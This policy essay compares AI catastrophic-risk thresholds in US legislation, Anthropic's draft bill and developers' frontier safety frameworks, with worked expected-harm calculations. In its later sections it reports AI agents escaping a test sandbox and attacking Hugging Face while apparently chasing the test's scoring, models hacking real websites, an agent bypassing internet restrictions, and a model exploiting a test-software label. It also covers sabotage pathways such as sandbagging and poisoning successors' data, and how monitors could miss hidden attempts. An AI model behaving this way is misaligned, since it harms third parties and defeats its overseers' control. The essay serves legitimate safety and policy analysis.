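Tam's *United States* reports that California's SB 53 has been in force since January 2026 and that New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027. Both cover certain risks of death, serious injury or major property damage. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* finds that a draft federal bill largely matched the two laws' definitions of "catastrophic risk". Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) reports that this draft, published in June, developed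 into the FRONTIER Act, which two members of Congress introduced in July.

The US House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will materially contribute to death or serious injury for more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage. Either harm is enough, but it must come from a single incident. The incident must also involve one of the following:

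- help with a chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or cyber weapon that is not publicly available
- a cyberattack by the model without meaningful human oversight, or other conduct that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it
- escape from the control of the developer or user

Help with weapons is misuse, and escape from control is loss of control. Unsupervised conduct can be either, because a criminal might tell a model to attack a bank, or the model might attack one while pursuing a harmless task.

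Neither the bill nor the two state laws set an acceptable probability for such an incident. Britain's HSE also uses 50 deaths in its criterion for major industrial sites, but adds a frequency of 1 in 5,000 a year. A developer given only a harm definition knows which incidents to consider but not how unlikely they must be.

The FRONTIER Act defines mitigation as acceptable if the model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, taking account of the probability and size of both. This sets no upper limit on the risk. If an assessor valued each death at $10 million, a model whose only catastrophic risk was a 10% chance of killing 1,000 people could pass with expected benefits of more than $1 billion. The people who benefit may also not be the people exposed to the danger.

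Large developers would identify their own risk thresholds and publish how they use them. Organisations licensed by the Department of Commerce would assess whether the very largest developers' safeguards were adequate. This would give outsiders a say in what is acceptable, but two assessors could disagree widely about the benefits.

The bill's wording can also affect the baseline. It excludes risk from information that people can already find in a similar form from a source other than a general-purpose AI model, so a developer couldn't rely on this exclusion just because a competitor's chatbot gives the same answer. But the part on weapons covers only assistance that is "not publicly available", and it doesn't specify whether answers from a competitor's public chatbot count as publicly available. A developer might use that phrase to bring back the moving baseline.

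The law would apply to models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations. The Department of Commerce would have to consider improvements in algorithms, but it could only raise this figure, not lower it. If those improvements made smaller training runs dangerous, Congress would have to change the law.

None of the federal proposals had become law by late November 2026. Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026) reported that in September senators were also discussing whether to require developers to take reasonable steps to prevent harm. Like Britain's ALARP rule, such a requirement would govern how much effort developers make to reduce risk without setting a level of risk.

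### Anthropic's draft bill

In October 2026, the press reported that the AI developer Anthropic had given members of Congress its own draft bill. CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers* says the bill would let the government block a model only if it posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of causing more than $1 billion in damage. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or the model's escape from its developer's control. The Department of Commerce would have to ask a federal judge to block the model.

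Either harm alone is probably enough, though press accounts are not entirely consistent. Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), from the law firm, treats the harms as alternatives, as does the text of the FRONTIER Act. Mother Jones' *Anthropic’s AI safety bill has an alarming threshold for government action* (2026) quotes the same "or", but then says that the government could not act against a model that might kill only a few people or cause less than $1 billion in damage. Read literally, that would require both harms, so the law would not cover a cyberattack that killed 200 hospital patients and did $400 million in damage.

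Mother Jones objects that the threshold is too high and excludes other harms, such as fraud. The list of risks is also shorter than the one in Anthropic's own framework, published in June. According to Quartz (2026), that framework included a fourth category, the use of AI to speed up AI development.

The word "imminent" may matter more than the figures. A judge could find that no particular attack was imminent even if a model had a 1% chance of contributing to a thousand deaths over the next ten years. *Leaked Anthropic Draft AI Regulatory Bill Is Unacceptable and Troubling*, by thezvi, quotes the policy advocate Nathan Calvin, who says the government would also have to show that no alternative would prevent the catastrophe. The court would have to consider how blocking the model would harm the developer. Calvin calls this an "absurdly high bar". Supporters of a high bar can reply that a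 government might otherwise use the power against a company it disliked.

Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's work with the federal government, replied that the aim was to let a court, supported by an independent evaluator's assessment, block a model with dangerous capabilities and insufficient safeguards. thezvi reproduces the reply in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*. The standard Cimino describes is closer to a capability threshold than to the imminent harm described in the press. A court could compare it with test results if the law or a regulator specified which capabilities were dangerous and how well the safeguards had to work.

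## Setting thresholds for misuse of AI

A misuse threshold usually specifies an actor, a harmful task and how much help a model must give before the developer has to act. It also includes the safeguards the developer must then apply. For example, a company might decide that if its model can help someone with a biology degree make a known virus, it will block requests for such help and guard the model against theft.

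This threshold resembles a design-basis threat because it describes an attacker without estimating how often such attackers appear. Unlike a nuclear plant's defences, which have to stop the attacker, a developer's safeguards have to stop the model from helping. Someone who gets no help may still attack, so the threshold concerns marginal risk, meaning the risk the model adds.

Under the approach in *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks*, when a measure of risk reaches one level, a measure of the safeguards must reach another, and the company should explain why this keeps the residual risk below a stated limit. A company that states no limit still accepts some level of risk through its choice of safeguards, but outsiders can't easily challenge that level. In the paper's review, overall framework scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic. A company that copied the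 best practice of its peers on every point would have scored 54%.

### Biological and chemical weapons

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in the version effective from 8 July, sets two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, CB-1 and CB-2. CB-1 covers existing kinds of weapon and people with basic technical training. CB-2 covers new weapons, and a model reaches it if a well-resourced team could use the model in place of a leading specialist, of whom there may be only hundreds in the world. Anthropic (2026) revised CB-2 in May to match the threat more closely.

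OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) has two levels, High and Critical. It counts a harm as severe if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people, or if the damage runs to hundreds of billions of dollars.

| Threshold | Actor | Task | Scale of harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, CB-1 | People with, for example, an undergraduate science degree | Make or obtain a weapon and use it | "Catastrophic", with no figure |
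| Anthropic, CB-2 | A team with millions of dollars and help from recent PhDs | Design a new weapon and use it | Comparable to COVID-19 or worse |
| OpenAI, High | Anyone with a basic relevant technical background | Create a known threat | Severe harm, as defined above |
| OpenAI, Critical | An expert, or the model working without people | Develop a highly dangerous new threat, or carry out every step of making a new or regulated one | Possibly millions of deaths |

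The upper thresholds look alike but could classify the same model differently. Anthropic's threshold concerns a team that lacks a leading specialist, while OpenAI's concerns an actor who is already an expert. A model that knew as much as a leading specialist, but no more, might cross Anthropic's threshold and not OpenAI's, because an expert would gain little from it.

Both companies compare the model's help with a fixed baseline. OpenAI's baseline for its High threshold is the tools available in 2021, and Anthropic's baseline for CB-2 is a world with only the best AI models of 2023. A competitor's release therefore doesn't loosen either threshold.

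Meta's 2025 framework instead bases its threshold on whether a model would "uniquely enable" a catastrophic scenario. Read literally, this means a model can't cross the threshold if another model already gives the same help. Meta distinguishes attackers by skill for biological and chemical weapons, but gives no probability. Google DeepMind's 2025 framework is closer in form to a risk threshold. Its threshold depends on whether a model helps actors with low to medium resources enough to cause additional expected harm "at severe scale", but the framework doesn't quantify the likelihood or severity of that harm.

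Apart from xAI, which has published some numerical limits, these developers describe uplift in words. Anthropic's first threshold requires "significant" help and OpenAI's requires "meaningful" help. Neither company says whether it means a relative or an absolute increase in an attacker's chance of success.

### Cyberattacks

OpenAI has the same two levels for cyberattacks. A model reaches High if it removes the bottlenecks that limit attacks today, for example by running whole operations against reasonably well-protected targets. It reaches Critical if it meets either of two conditions:

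- It can find previously unknown flaws of all severity levels in many well-protected critical systems, and write working code to exploit them, without human help.
- It can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on well-protected targets when given only a general goal.

Neither level specifies the attacker's skill, presumably because the model carries out most of the attack. Under the second Critical condition, the attacker only has to tell the model what he wants. The thresholds also give no probability, and they rely on OpenAI's general definition for the scale of harm. Anthropic's policy has no equivalent threshold for cyberattacks.

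OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes three catastrophic scenarios that OpenAI considers when applying the Critical threshold: self-spreading code in a widely used system, disruption of critical infrastructure, and a break-in to the international financial system with "multibillion-dollar consequences". That phrase could describe a loss of $5 billion, far below the hundreds of billions in the general definition.

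### The safeguards that follow

At OpenAI's High level, the company must have strong safeguards against misuse before it releases the model, and strong security to prevent theft. At the Critical level, the 2025 framework says that OpenAI will halt further development until it has specified safeguards and security controls that meet a Critical standard, but the framework does not define that standard.

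Anthropic responds to CB-1 by keeping or improving its present protections. These include classifiers, separate programs that check conversations for dangerous content, and rewards for outsiders who find ways around them. For CB-2, it promises protections that are at least as strong and cover a wider range of uses.

Separately from these plans, Anthropic recommends that all AI developers make a strong argument that using or stealing their models will not make attackers significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe. At CB-2, this would probably require defences that even a well-funded group could not reliably defeat. Anthropic does not commit to this unconditionally, arguing that if one careful company paused while others continued, the least careful would set the pace of development.

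That may be true, but it weakens the threshold. If a model reached CB-2, Anthropic could follow its own plan in full and still not reach the level of safety it recommends for everyone. The recommendation also doesn't say how large an increase in likelihood is "significant", and a limit would have to be precise about that.

### Evidence on biological uplift

The most direct way to measure uplift is to give a model to some people but not others and compare what they achieve. In a trial reported in 2026, researchers randomly assigned 153 novices to do laboratory work with or without models from mid-2025. The groups did not differ significantly on the main outcome.

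This is useful evidence that those models did not turn most novices into competent laboratory workers, but it does not rule out a smaller effect. Suppose the groups were equal in size and 5% of people without the model would succeed. The trial would then have an 80% chance of detecting an effect only if the model raised the success rate to about 20%. It could easily miss a doubling from 5% to 10%. The models of late 2026 are also more capable than those in the trial.

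Developers release models too often to run a large laboratory trial for each one, so they rely mainly on written tests. OpenAI used four such tests to decide whether GPT-6 Astra, which it released in September 2026, had reached the High threshold for biology. Because the model refuses to answer some questions that look dangerous, OpenAI also calculates a score that counts each refusal as correct. This gives an upper bound on how the model would score if it answered every question.

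| Test | Level that suggests High | Astra's score | Score with refusals counted as correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virology problems, some with images | 31% | 56% | 63% |
| Errors in published laboratory methods | 54% | 41% | 45% |
| Practical knowledge that is hard to find in print | 80% | 63% | 90% |
| Errors in unpublished laboratory methods | 36% | 48% | 63% |

Astra exceeded the level on three of the four tests, so OpenAI is treating it as High to be cautious. The result on the third test depends on counting refusals as correct. OpenAI thinks the third and fourth tests may have become so easy that they no longer distinguish between models, and is considering dropping them.

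The levels are based on the performance of human experts, and in three of the tests a model passes if it outperforms about 80% of them. Passing shows that the model's answers contain knowledge a novice lacks, but the novice would still have to carry out the work by hand. High test scores are therefore compatible with a laboratory trial that showed no clear effect. OpenAI says further laboratory studies might change its conclusion.

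The Critical level is harder to test because it concerns weapons that don't exist yet. OpenAI instead uses harmless or less dangerous tasks that need similar skills. In one, the model predicts how well three bat coronaviruses can enter cells through the proteins of 35 mammals. The best score from any version of Astra was 0.45, below the threshold of 0.75 that would suggest the Critical level. Astra also did not cross the thresholds in the other three tests. OpenAI admits these thresholds are difficult to set. For all three of its new tests, it relied partly on internal discussions and a survey of 14 outside experts.

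A low score can also mean that the test is poor. OpenAI has retired an older test in which the model had to pick the one protein out of five that would bind to a target. The model wasn't supposed to know that only one was correct, but some earlier versions worked this out from a label in the test software that included "single_true".

SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies biological risks, tested Astra separately. Astra scored 57.8% on a virology test, the highest score SecureBio has recorded on it so far, but did worse than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, on another test. Overall, the evidence supports treating Astra as High, but it doesn't show how much the model would increase a novice's chance of making a weapon.

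### The first model to reach Critical

Astra's results in cybersecurity were much clearer. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) said the company could not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical threshold. OpenAI paused any internal work on the model that was not done under stricter security rules. On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) confirmed that Astra had become the first model to cross the threshold. OpenAI released Astra two days later.

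OpenAI's experts had Astra attack a widely used browser and the core of an operating system. They supervised it for safety but gave it no ideas for the attacks. After 29 hours, Astra had found several previously unknown flaws in the browser and combined them to run its own code outside the browser's protections. The experts then noticed that this copy lacked some of the usual defences, and Astra needed another 12 hours to adapt the attack to the official version. Within 12 hours, it also found a way to gain greater privileges on the operating system.

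Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known flaws into working attacks. OpenAI thinks this score may be inflated because some of the flaws were probably in Astra's training data. In one task, Astra failed to exploit the flaw it was given and used a different one from memory instead. OpenAI built a new version of the test from flaws disclosed after Astra's training data ended. Astra still did far better than Sol on this version, and used two flaws that nobody had reported before.

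The outside testing company Irregular reported more mixed results. Astra solved 86 of Irregular's 226 challenges involving real software and hardware, and Sol solved 34, but Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target. Neither model solved any of the seven hardest challenges.

Whether this meets the first condition depends on the meaning of "many" and "hardened". OpenAI's published expert tests describe success against one browser and one operating system. Two systems are not obviously "many", and OpenAI and Irregular may define "hardened" differently. OpenAI made the cautious choice, but another company with the same wording and the same results could have called the model High.

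### What OpenAI did after the threshold was crossed

The framework says that OpenAI will halt development of a Critical model until it has specified adequate safeguards. In practice, the company stopped some work and continued the rest under new controls. In July, OpenAI agents running a cyber test broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Astra was not involved, but OpenAI paused some training, including part of Astra's, for two weeks afterwards. It held back its largest training run for future versions until 28 August but continued smaller-scale work.

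*OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported on 18 August that the company was also revising its whole framework and that its new monitoring added about 20% to computing costs. Some revision was necessary because the framework had never defined the Critical standard. But a company that writes the standard while a model is waiting for release knows which safeguard requirements the model can already meet, and has a commercial reason to choose those. It would be safer to write the standard before any model comes close to needing it.

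OpenAI concluded that its safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm, but it did not publish an estimate of the remaining risk. The main restriction is on who can use the model's most advanced cyber abilities. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reported that a small group of testers would get access. A programme called Daybreak Blue would later extend access to more people who defend computer systems.

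OpenAI found that with ordinary access, Astra completed 2.4% of requests to write code that demonstrates a flaw, compared with 92% with Daybreak Blue. Users can therefore get very different help from the same model depending on their access, but a threshold based on what the model can do applies equally to all of them.

OpenAI also expects the safeguards to interrupt some legitimate work, including defensive work, and to let some harmful actions through. In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) said the company was holding back the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra, because it needed more time to meet its safety standards.

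### From uplift to expected deaths

A developer could state how much risk remains by estimating the expected harm. In a hypothetical example, ten groups a year try to carry out a biological attack, each with a 0.1% chance of success, and a successful attack kills 10,000 people. The expected number of deaths is 10 × 0.001 × 10,000 = 100 a year.

A new model without safeguards raises the chance of success to 0.3%. Expected deaths rise to 300 a year, 200 more than without the model. If safeguards remove 95% of the uplift, the chance of success is 0.11% and the model adds 10 expected deaths a year.

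The number of extra deaths is the product of four inputs: the number of attempts, the uplift, the share of the uplift that gets past the safeguards, and the deaths per successful attack. Doubling any input doubles the result, so the input that matters most is the one analysts know least about. The table shows the effect of changing one input at a time, with safeguards in place and the other inputs at their original values.

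| Input | Favourable value | Extra deaths a year | Unfavourable value | Extra deaths a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attempts a year | 3 | 3 | 30 | 30 |
| Chance of success with the model, before safeguards | 0.2% | 5 | 0.5% | 20 |
| Uplift removed by safeguards | 99% | 2 | 80% | 40 |
| Deaths per successful attack | 1,000 | 1 | 1 million | 1,000 |

With these ranges, the estimate depends most on the number of deaths per attack. The range for that number is wide but not absurd, since OpenAI's framework refers to thousands of victims in its general definition and to millions of deaths at the Critical level. The average number of deaths per attack depends mostly on the worst cases. If nine successful attacks in ten killed 1,000 people and the tenth killed a million, the average would be about 100,000 and the model would add roughly 100 deaths a year.

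A developer's tests provide little information about how deadly a pathogen is. They can help estimate the uplift and the strength of the safeguards, which have narrower ranges here. Better tests would still be worth having, because the developer can change those two inputs but not the pathogen's deadliness.

The result also depends on whether the model attracts more attackers. If attempts double to 20 a year because people believe the model will help them, expected deaths with the safeguards are 20 × 0.0011 × 10,000 = 220 a year. That is 120 more than without the model, even though the safeguards still remove 95% of the uplift for each group.

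With the original ten attempts and the safeguards in place, the model adds a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of an attack that kills 10,000 people. HSE's limit for industrial sites, extended at a slope of −1, would allow such an accident once in a million years, so the model would exceed it by a factor of 1,000. Whether the model would exceed the companies' own thresholds is unclear, because under their wording someone would have to decide whether a rise from 0.1% to 0.11% is significant.

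### Published models of misuse risk

In December 2025, SaferAI, which reviewed the developers' frameworks, published a more detailed version of this calculation for cyberattacks. Its risk models split an attack into steps and estimate how AI changes the number of attackers, how often they attack, their chance of success and the damage. Experts link these estimates to an AI model's scores on cyber tests. A Monte Carlo simulation, like the one for tsunami loads, then gives a range of results instead of a single number.

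This approach accounts for the extra attackers that the simple example initially leaves out. It also shows which assumptions matter most, so researchers can work on those. Its weakness is that linking test scores to real attacks still relies on judgement.

The number of attempts may matter more for cyberattacks than for biological attacks, because an attacker can cheaply repeat a cyberattack against many targets. Irregular estimated that each successful solution in its tests cost about a third as much with Astra as with Sol at the same price per unit of text. At that ratio, an attacker with a fixed budget could afford about three times as many successes, so total damage could rise even if the damage from each success stayed the same.

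### How much uplift safeguards remove

The 95% figure in the example is also difficult to measure. SecureBio found that Astra with its safeguards refused 82.9% of the biological requests it should refuse and allowed 95.3% of harmless ones. That refusal rate doesn't mean the safeguards remove 82.9% of the uplift.

Suppose an attacker needs answers to ten questions, and each attempt at a question has an independent 17.1% chance of succeeding. With one attempt at each, he has almost no chance of getting all ten answers. With five attempts at each, the chance is about 0.7%, and with 20 it is about 79%. OpenAI expects that an attacker would need repeated help over several steps, and it bans the accounts of users who keep asking. In this example, the bans matter as much as the refusals, because they limit the number of attempts.

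In reality, the attempts are unlikely to be independent, because an attacker may find a jailbreak, a way of wording requests that gets past the safeguards on many questions. If a jailbreak removed all protection for one month a year in the example with ten attempts, the model would add about 26 deaths a year instead of 10. Four outside companies that tested Astra found no jailbreak that met OpenAI's criteria for a serious one. OpenAI's own automated searches found new jailbreaks that produced help with cyberattacks, and the company says it has added protections against them.

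In November 2026, the Frontier Model Forum proposed a common scale for rating jailbreaks in cybersecurity. Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* explains that the scale gives a jailbreak two scores for severity and two for likelihood, each from 0 to 3, and combines them into a rating from low to critical. The scale is a draft, open for comment until 21 December. Like a risk threshold, it combines severity and likelihood, but a score of 3 for ease of discovery doesn't estimate how many attackers will find the jailbreak. The baseline also moves as models improve, so the same jailbreak could get a lower rating in 2028 than in 2026 even if it allowed as much harm.

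## Setting thresholds for loss of control of AI

A misuse threshold describes an attacker and how much help a model may give them. This doesn't work for loss of control, because the harm would begin with the model itself. In a trial report on Anthropic's models, Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) describe these as risks that "initiate from the model's own behavior". Before that report, Anthropic's policy had mainly dealt with misuse by people.

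A standard for loss of control has to cover what a model tends to do as well as what it can do. Suppose one model tries to get round its developer's controls in 1 task in 1,000 and succeeds in 1 attempt in 100, so it succeeds once in 100,000 tasks. A newer model tries in only 1 task in 10,000 but succeeds in half its attempts, so it succeeds once in 20,000 tasks, five times as often as the older model.

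Anthropic announced a model called Mythos Preview in April 2026. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* reports that Anthropic called it both the company's best-aligned model so far, meaning the one that behaves most as intended, and the one with the greatest alignment-related risk. The company compared it to an experienced mountain guide, who may put clients in more danger than a careless novice.

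A model can damage its developer's own systems as soon as staff start using it, whereas members of the public can't misuse it until the developer releases it or someone steals it. OpenAI's requirements for a Critical model therefore apply during development, whether or not the company plans to release the model.

The probability of loss of control is harder to estimate than that of misuse. Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues (2026) explain in *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* why SaferAI's step-by-step calculations for cyberattacks do not work for loss of control. There is no accepted list of the steps that lead to it, no catastrophe of this kind has ever happened, and tests of what models tend to do are still immature.

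### What triggers action

Developers' frameworks mostly base their loss-of-control thresholds on a model's ability to automate AI research and to act against oversight. The table compares Anthropic's July 2026 policy with the 2025 frameworks of OpenAI and Google DeepMind.

| Developer | Ability to automate AI research | Ability to act against oversight |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | The model could replace all the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or AI progress doubles in speed, plausibly because of automation | A widely trusted model with access to sensitive assets could plausibly carry out sabotage that makes a later global catastrophe much more likely |
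| OpenAI | Critical: the model is a superhuman research scientist, or produces a new generation of models in a fifth of the time it took in 2024 | No threshold, although OpenAI studies the risk |
| Google DeepMind | The model could do the work of any Google team that improves AI, at a similar cost | The model is aware and stealthy enough that, without extra safeguards, the company can't rule out that it would seriously undermine human control |

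In China, Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI published a joint framework in 2025. It uses "yellow lines" as early warnings and "red lines" for intolerable risk, and accounts for what a model can do, where it runs, and where the threat comes from.

Automated research is a proxy for risk, since faster research isn't harmful in itself. Anthropic includes it because faster AI progress could make every other threat develop very quickly. By then, AI systems might also do much of the research the company relies on to judge whether its models are safe.

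The triggers differ in strictness. Anthropic compares the speed of progress with what it would expect without significant help from AI, and with the fastest sustained progress it has seen without that help. If models normally improve ninefold a year by its measure, the trigger is an 81-fold (9 × 9) improvement in a year, or two years' progress in one. OpenAI's measure requires progress five times as fast as in 2024. If automation tripled the speed of progress, Anthropic's threshold would be met and that part of OpenAI's would not.

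It's also difficult to know whether a model has crossed such a threshold. A company whose progress doubles has to estimate how much of the increase came from automation and how much from extra staff or computers. In February 2026, Anthropic said it was becoming harder to confidently rule out that a model had crossed its earlier threshold for AI research, and that doing so required more subjective judgements than it would like.

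The threshold for acting against oversight is closer to the harm. Anthropic bases it on what a model could do "if directed toward this goal", so a well-behaved model can still cross it. The model's tendencies matter later, when the developer argues that the risk is acceptable. Anthropic recommends that every developer make a strong argument that its systems won't carry out sabotage "leading to irreversibly and substantially higher odds of a later global catastrophe". At first, this argument can rely mainly on the model's inability to carry out such sabotage.

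At this threshold, Anthropic itself plans to describe its models, monitoring and the level of risk in regular reports. It expects to meet its recommendation but doesn't guarantee it. Crossing the threshold by itself therefore requires the company to publish an assessment, but not to stop anything.

A developer can also act on observed behaviour, such as a model deceiving its users or exceeding its permissions. Such behaviour is direct evidence of a problem, but its absence is weaker evidence of safety because the model may recognise that it is being tested. Waiting for bad behaviour would also be a poor way to guard against irreversible sabotage. None of the frameworks in the table sets a rate of bad behaviour at which the developer must act.

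### The February 2026 verdict

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in February, rated the risk of sabotage by the company's models "very low but not negligible". It defines sabotage as a model using its access within an organisation to tamper with systems or decisions, without being told to, in a way that makes a future catastrophe more likely. For instance, a model might alter the results of safety research. The analysis focuses on Claude Opus 4.6, which was then Anthropic's most capable model and the one its staff used most.

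The verdict rests on four claims about the model:

- Experience with earlier models, and the incentives in training, give little reason to expect dangerous goals.
- Tests found no dangerous goals that the model pursues consistently, and only limited bad behaviour in particular contexts.
- The model couldn't have undermined those tests.
- The model has little ability to reason without leaving a visible record or to complete long tasks alone.

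Anthropic then considers its security and monitoring, and examines eight ways sabotage could lead to catastrophe. A model might hold back effort on safety research, hide weaknesses in code for a later model to use, corrupt the data used to train its successors, or copy itself to outside computers. It might also keep running unnoticed on Anthropic's own machines, or interfere with other AI companies or governments.

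The argument depends heavily on the claim that the model couldn't undermine the tests, because passing a test proves little if the model can fool the testers. METR (2026) reviewed the argument and agreed with its conclusion, but found several supporting claims weak without more analysis and experiments. METR also said it was more confident because the model had already been in public use for weeks without a major incident.

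Five weeks without an incident would show, with 95% confidence, only that incidents happen less often than about once every 12 days. Such a record also provides little evidence about sabotage that leaves no visible sign.

METR was more critical of another part of the report, which rated the risk from automated research "very low". METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* concluded that the evidence did not adequately support that rating.

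### Why "very low" became "low"

Anthropic has now published at least four verdicts on this risk.

| Date | Models considered | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Models in use in summer 2025 | Very low, but not fully negligible |
| February 2026 | Mainly Claude Opus 4.6 | Very low but not negligible |
| April 2026 | Mythos Preview | Very low, but higher than for previous models |
| August 2026 | Current models, including the unreleased Model 2 | Low |

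The October verdict comes from Bowman and colleagues, and the April one from Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026). According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, the latest report is dated 14 August and covers the period up to 15 July.

In the August report, Anthropic calculates the risk from each kind of misalignment by multiplying the probability that it occurs, the harm expected if it does, and the share of that harm that safeguards fail to prevent. "Pervasive" misalignment affects a model's behaviour across a broad range of situations, while "context-dependent" misalignment appears only in conditions narrow enough for testers to miss. *Anthropic Risk Report*, by the blogger thezvi, goes through the claims Anthropic uses to argue that these risks are small.

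| Anthropic's claim | thezvi's view |
|---|---|
| 1. Models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities | Probably true for now |
| 2. Expected harm from known misalignment is low | Reasonable, if only catastrophic harm counts |
| 3. Unknown, severe, pervasive misalignment is very unlikely | Agrees, with doubts about some of the arguments |
| 4. Expected harm from unknown, severe, context-dependent misalignment is low | Probably true, but the arguments seem weak |
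| 5. Safeguards are likely to prevent catastrophic harm from known or context-dependent misalignment | Sceptical |
| 6. Safeguards are somewhat likely to prevent catastrophic harm from unknown pervasive misalignment | Disagrees |
| 7. The eight pathways are a sufficient list of threats | Disagrees |

An eighth claim concerns misalignment that somebody causes on purpose, and Anthropic rates that risk as low.

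The first claim matters most. According to thezvi, Anthropic accepts that many of the other claims would fail if it were false. For example, Anthropic argues that a model would have to make many attempts to cause a catastrophe and that monitors would catch at least one. If monitors have a 10% chance of catching each attempt, and the attempts are independent, they have a 99.5% chance of catching at least one of 50. If the model is good at hiding its actions and the chance of catching each attempt falls to 0.1%, the chance of catching at least one falls to about 5%.

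The claim about unknown pervasive misalignment also risks overstating how well safeguards would work. Misalignment stays unknown only if it has already escaped detection, so safeguards are probably worse than usual at finding it. If the chance of such misalignment is 1 in 1,000 and safeguards fail 10% of the time, the chance of harm is 1 in 10,000. Raising the failure rate to 90% makes that chance nine times higher.

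Monitoring can miss a great deal, as Anthropic's record shows. In some cybersecurity tests, Anthropic told its models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a setup mistake connected them to the real internet. According to thezvi, this happened 141,006 times, and in three of those cases models hacked real websites. Anthropic noticed only after events at OpenAI prompted it to review its old records.

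These incidents are weak evidence of dangerous goals, because Anthropic had told the models that nothing was real, but they are stronger evidence against relying on the monitors. Anthropic has given METR wide access to investigate the incidents independently, initially for eight weeks.

Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reports that Anthropic cited recent cybersecurity incidents when it raised the rating from "very low" to "low". According to thezvi, Anthropic thought the claims about naturally arising misalignment still supported "very low", but chose "low" out of caution because it had become less certain. The two explanations are consistent if the incidents contributed to that uncertainty.

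The two reports also define the risk differently. Anthropic's February definition included innocent mistakes in high-stakes situations, but the August one excludes honest mistakes, according to thezvi. The rating therefore rose even though it covered fewer kinds of failure. thezvi considers the exclusion a serious gap because an AI system can do great harm while carelessly pursuing an ordinary task.

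The higher rating had no automatic consequence. Axios reports that Anthropic isn't slowing development broadly, though it has no plan to release Model 2, which appears to be more powerful than the company's best public models.

### What probability the words stand for

In its February report, Anthropic rates risks in words, without probabilities, and uses those words loosely. The summary table lists three risks as "very low" and the risk from new biological and chemical weapons as "low", but the sentence below it describes all four as low.

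Anthropic is most concerned about sabotage that would raise the likelihood of a global catastrophe by half or more. If that likelihood were 2% without sabotage, successful sabotage that raised it by half would bring it to 3%, an increase of one percentage point. The table shows the risks that different meanings of "very low" would then imply, and compares them with the higher of Russell's two proposed limits for extinction, 1 in 100 million a year.

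| Yearly chance of successful sabotage | Added chance of catastrophe | Compared with Russell's higher limit |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 1 in 10,000 | 10,000 times higher |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 1 million | 100 times higher |
| 1 in 1 million | 1 in 100 million | Equal |

A reasonable person could call any of these chances of sabotage "very low", so the term could cover risks that differ by a factor of 10,000. The comparison is rough because a global catastrophe, as Anthropic uses the term, need not kill everyone.

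Anthropic could fairly object that it doesn't know enough to give a single figure for the risk, but that objection is weaker against a range. If Anthropic had said that "very low" meant between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in 1,000 a year, readers could tell whether the move to "low" meant a doubling of the risk or a hundredfold increase. They could also compare the rating with those of other companies.

The February report distinguishes marginal risk, which takes other companies' models as the baseline, from the risk if every developer had similar models and practices. However, Anthropic sets no ceiling for either, and uses a cost-benefit test for society to justify continuing.

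### The Hugging Face incident and OpenAI's response

Hundreds of OpenAI's agents escaped their isolated test environment and took part in the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI's technical report shows that the company did not identify its own agents as the likely attackers until a week after the attack ended. METR's investigation found that the agents seemed to be trying mainly to learn how the test was scored.

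Whether this was loss of control depends on the definition. Carlucci and colleagues note that some researchers reserve the term for a permanent loss of human oversight, while others include temporary departures from intended behaviour. People regained control of OpenAI's agents, but for several days nobody at the company was in a position to stop them.

The agents didn't need to be able to automate AI research to cause the incident, so a threshold based only on that ability could miss a similar one. thezvi argues that most of the harm at OpenAI was incidental, including accidental damage to the process for training models. A threshold that covers only deliberate sabotage could miss such harm.

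After the August pause in training, OpenAI began requiring a safety case before large training runs. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. Requiring one before training suits the risk of loss of control better than requiring a review before release, because a model may have had access to company systems for months before it is released. But the model doesn't exist before training, so the argument has to rely on earlier models and forecasts of the new model's capabilities.

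The Press Trust of India reported that on 20 September, despite the new controls, an agent in a training run got past a restriction on internet access and contacted an outside chatbot. OpenAI stopped that run and said it would pause other training, testing and tool use for its most capable models.

Later that month, OpenAI shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which, according to Reuters, had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests. OpenAI was clearly acting on the model's observed behaviour rather than its ability, although the company's 2025 framework doesn't specify how reliable a model has to be. A model that exceeded its authority in 1 task in 10,000 would do so 100 times a day if it carried out a million tasks a day.

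In November, OpenAI described a system of staged reviews for its models. Such reviews let a company compare its forecasts with what a model does and stop before the next stage. They work as a threshold only if the company decides in advance which results would make it stop.

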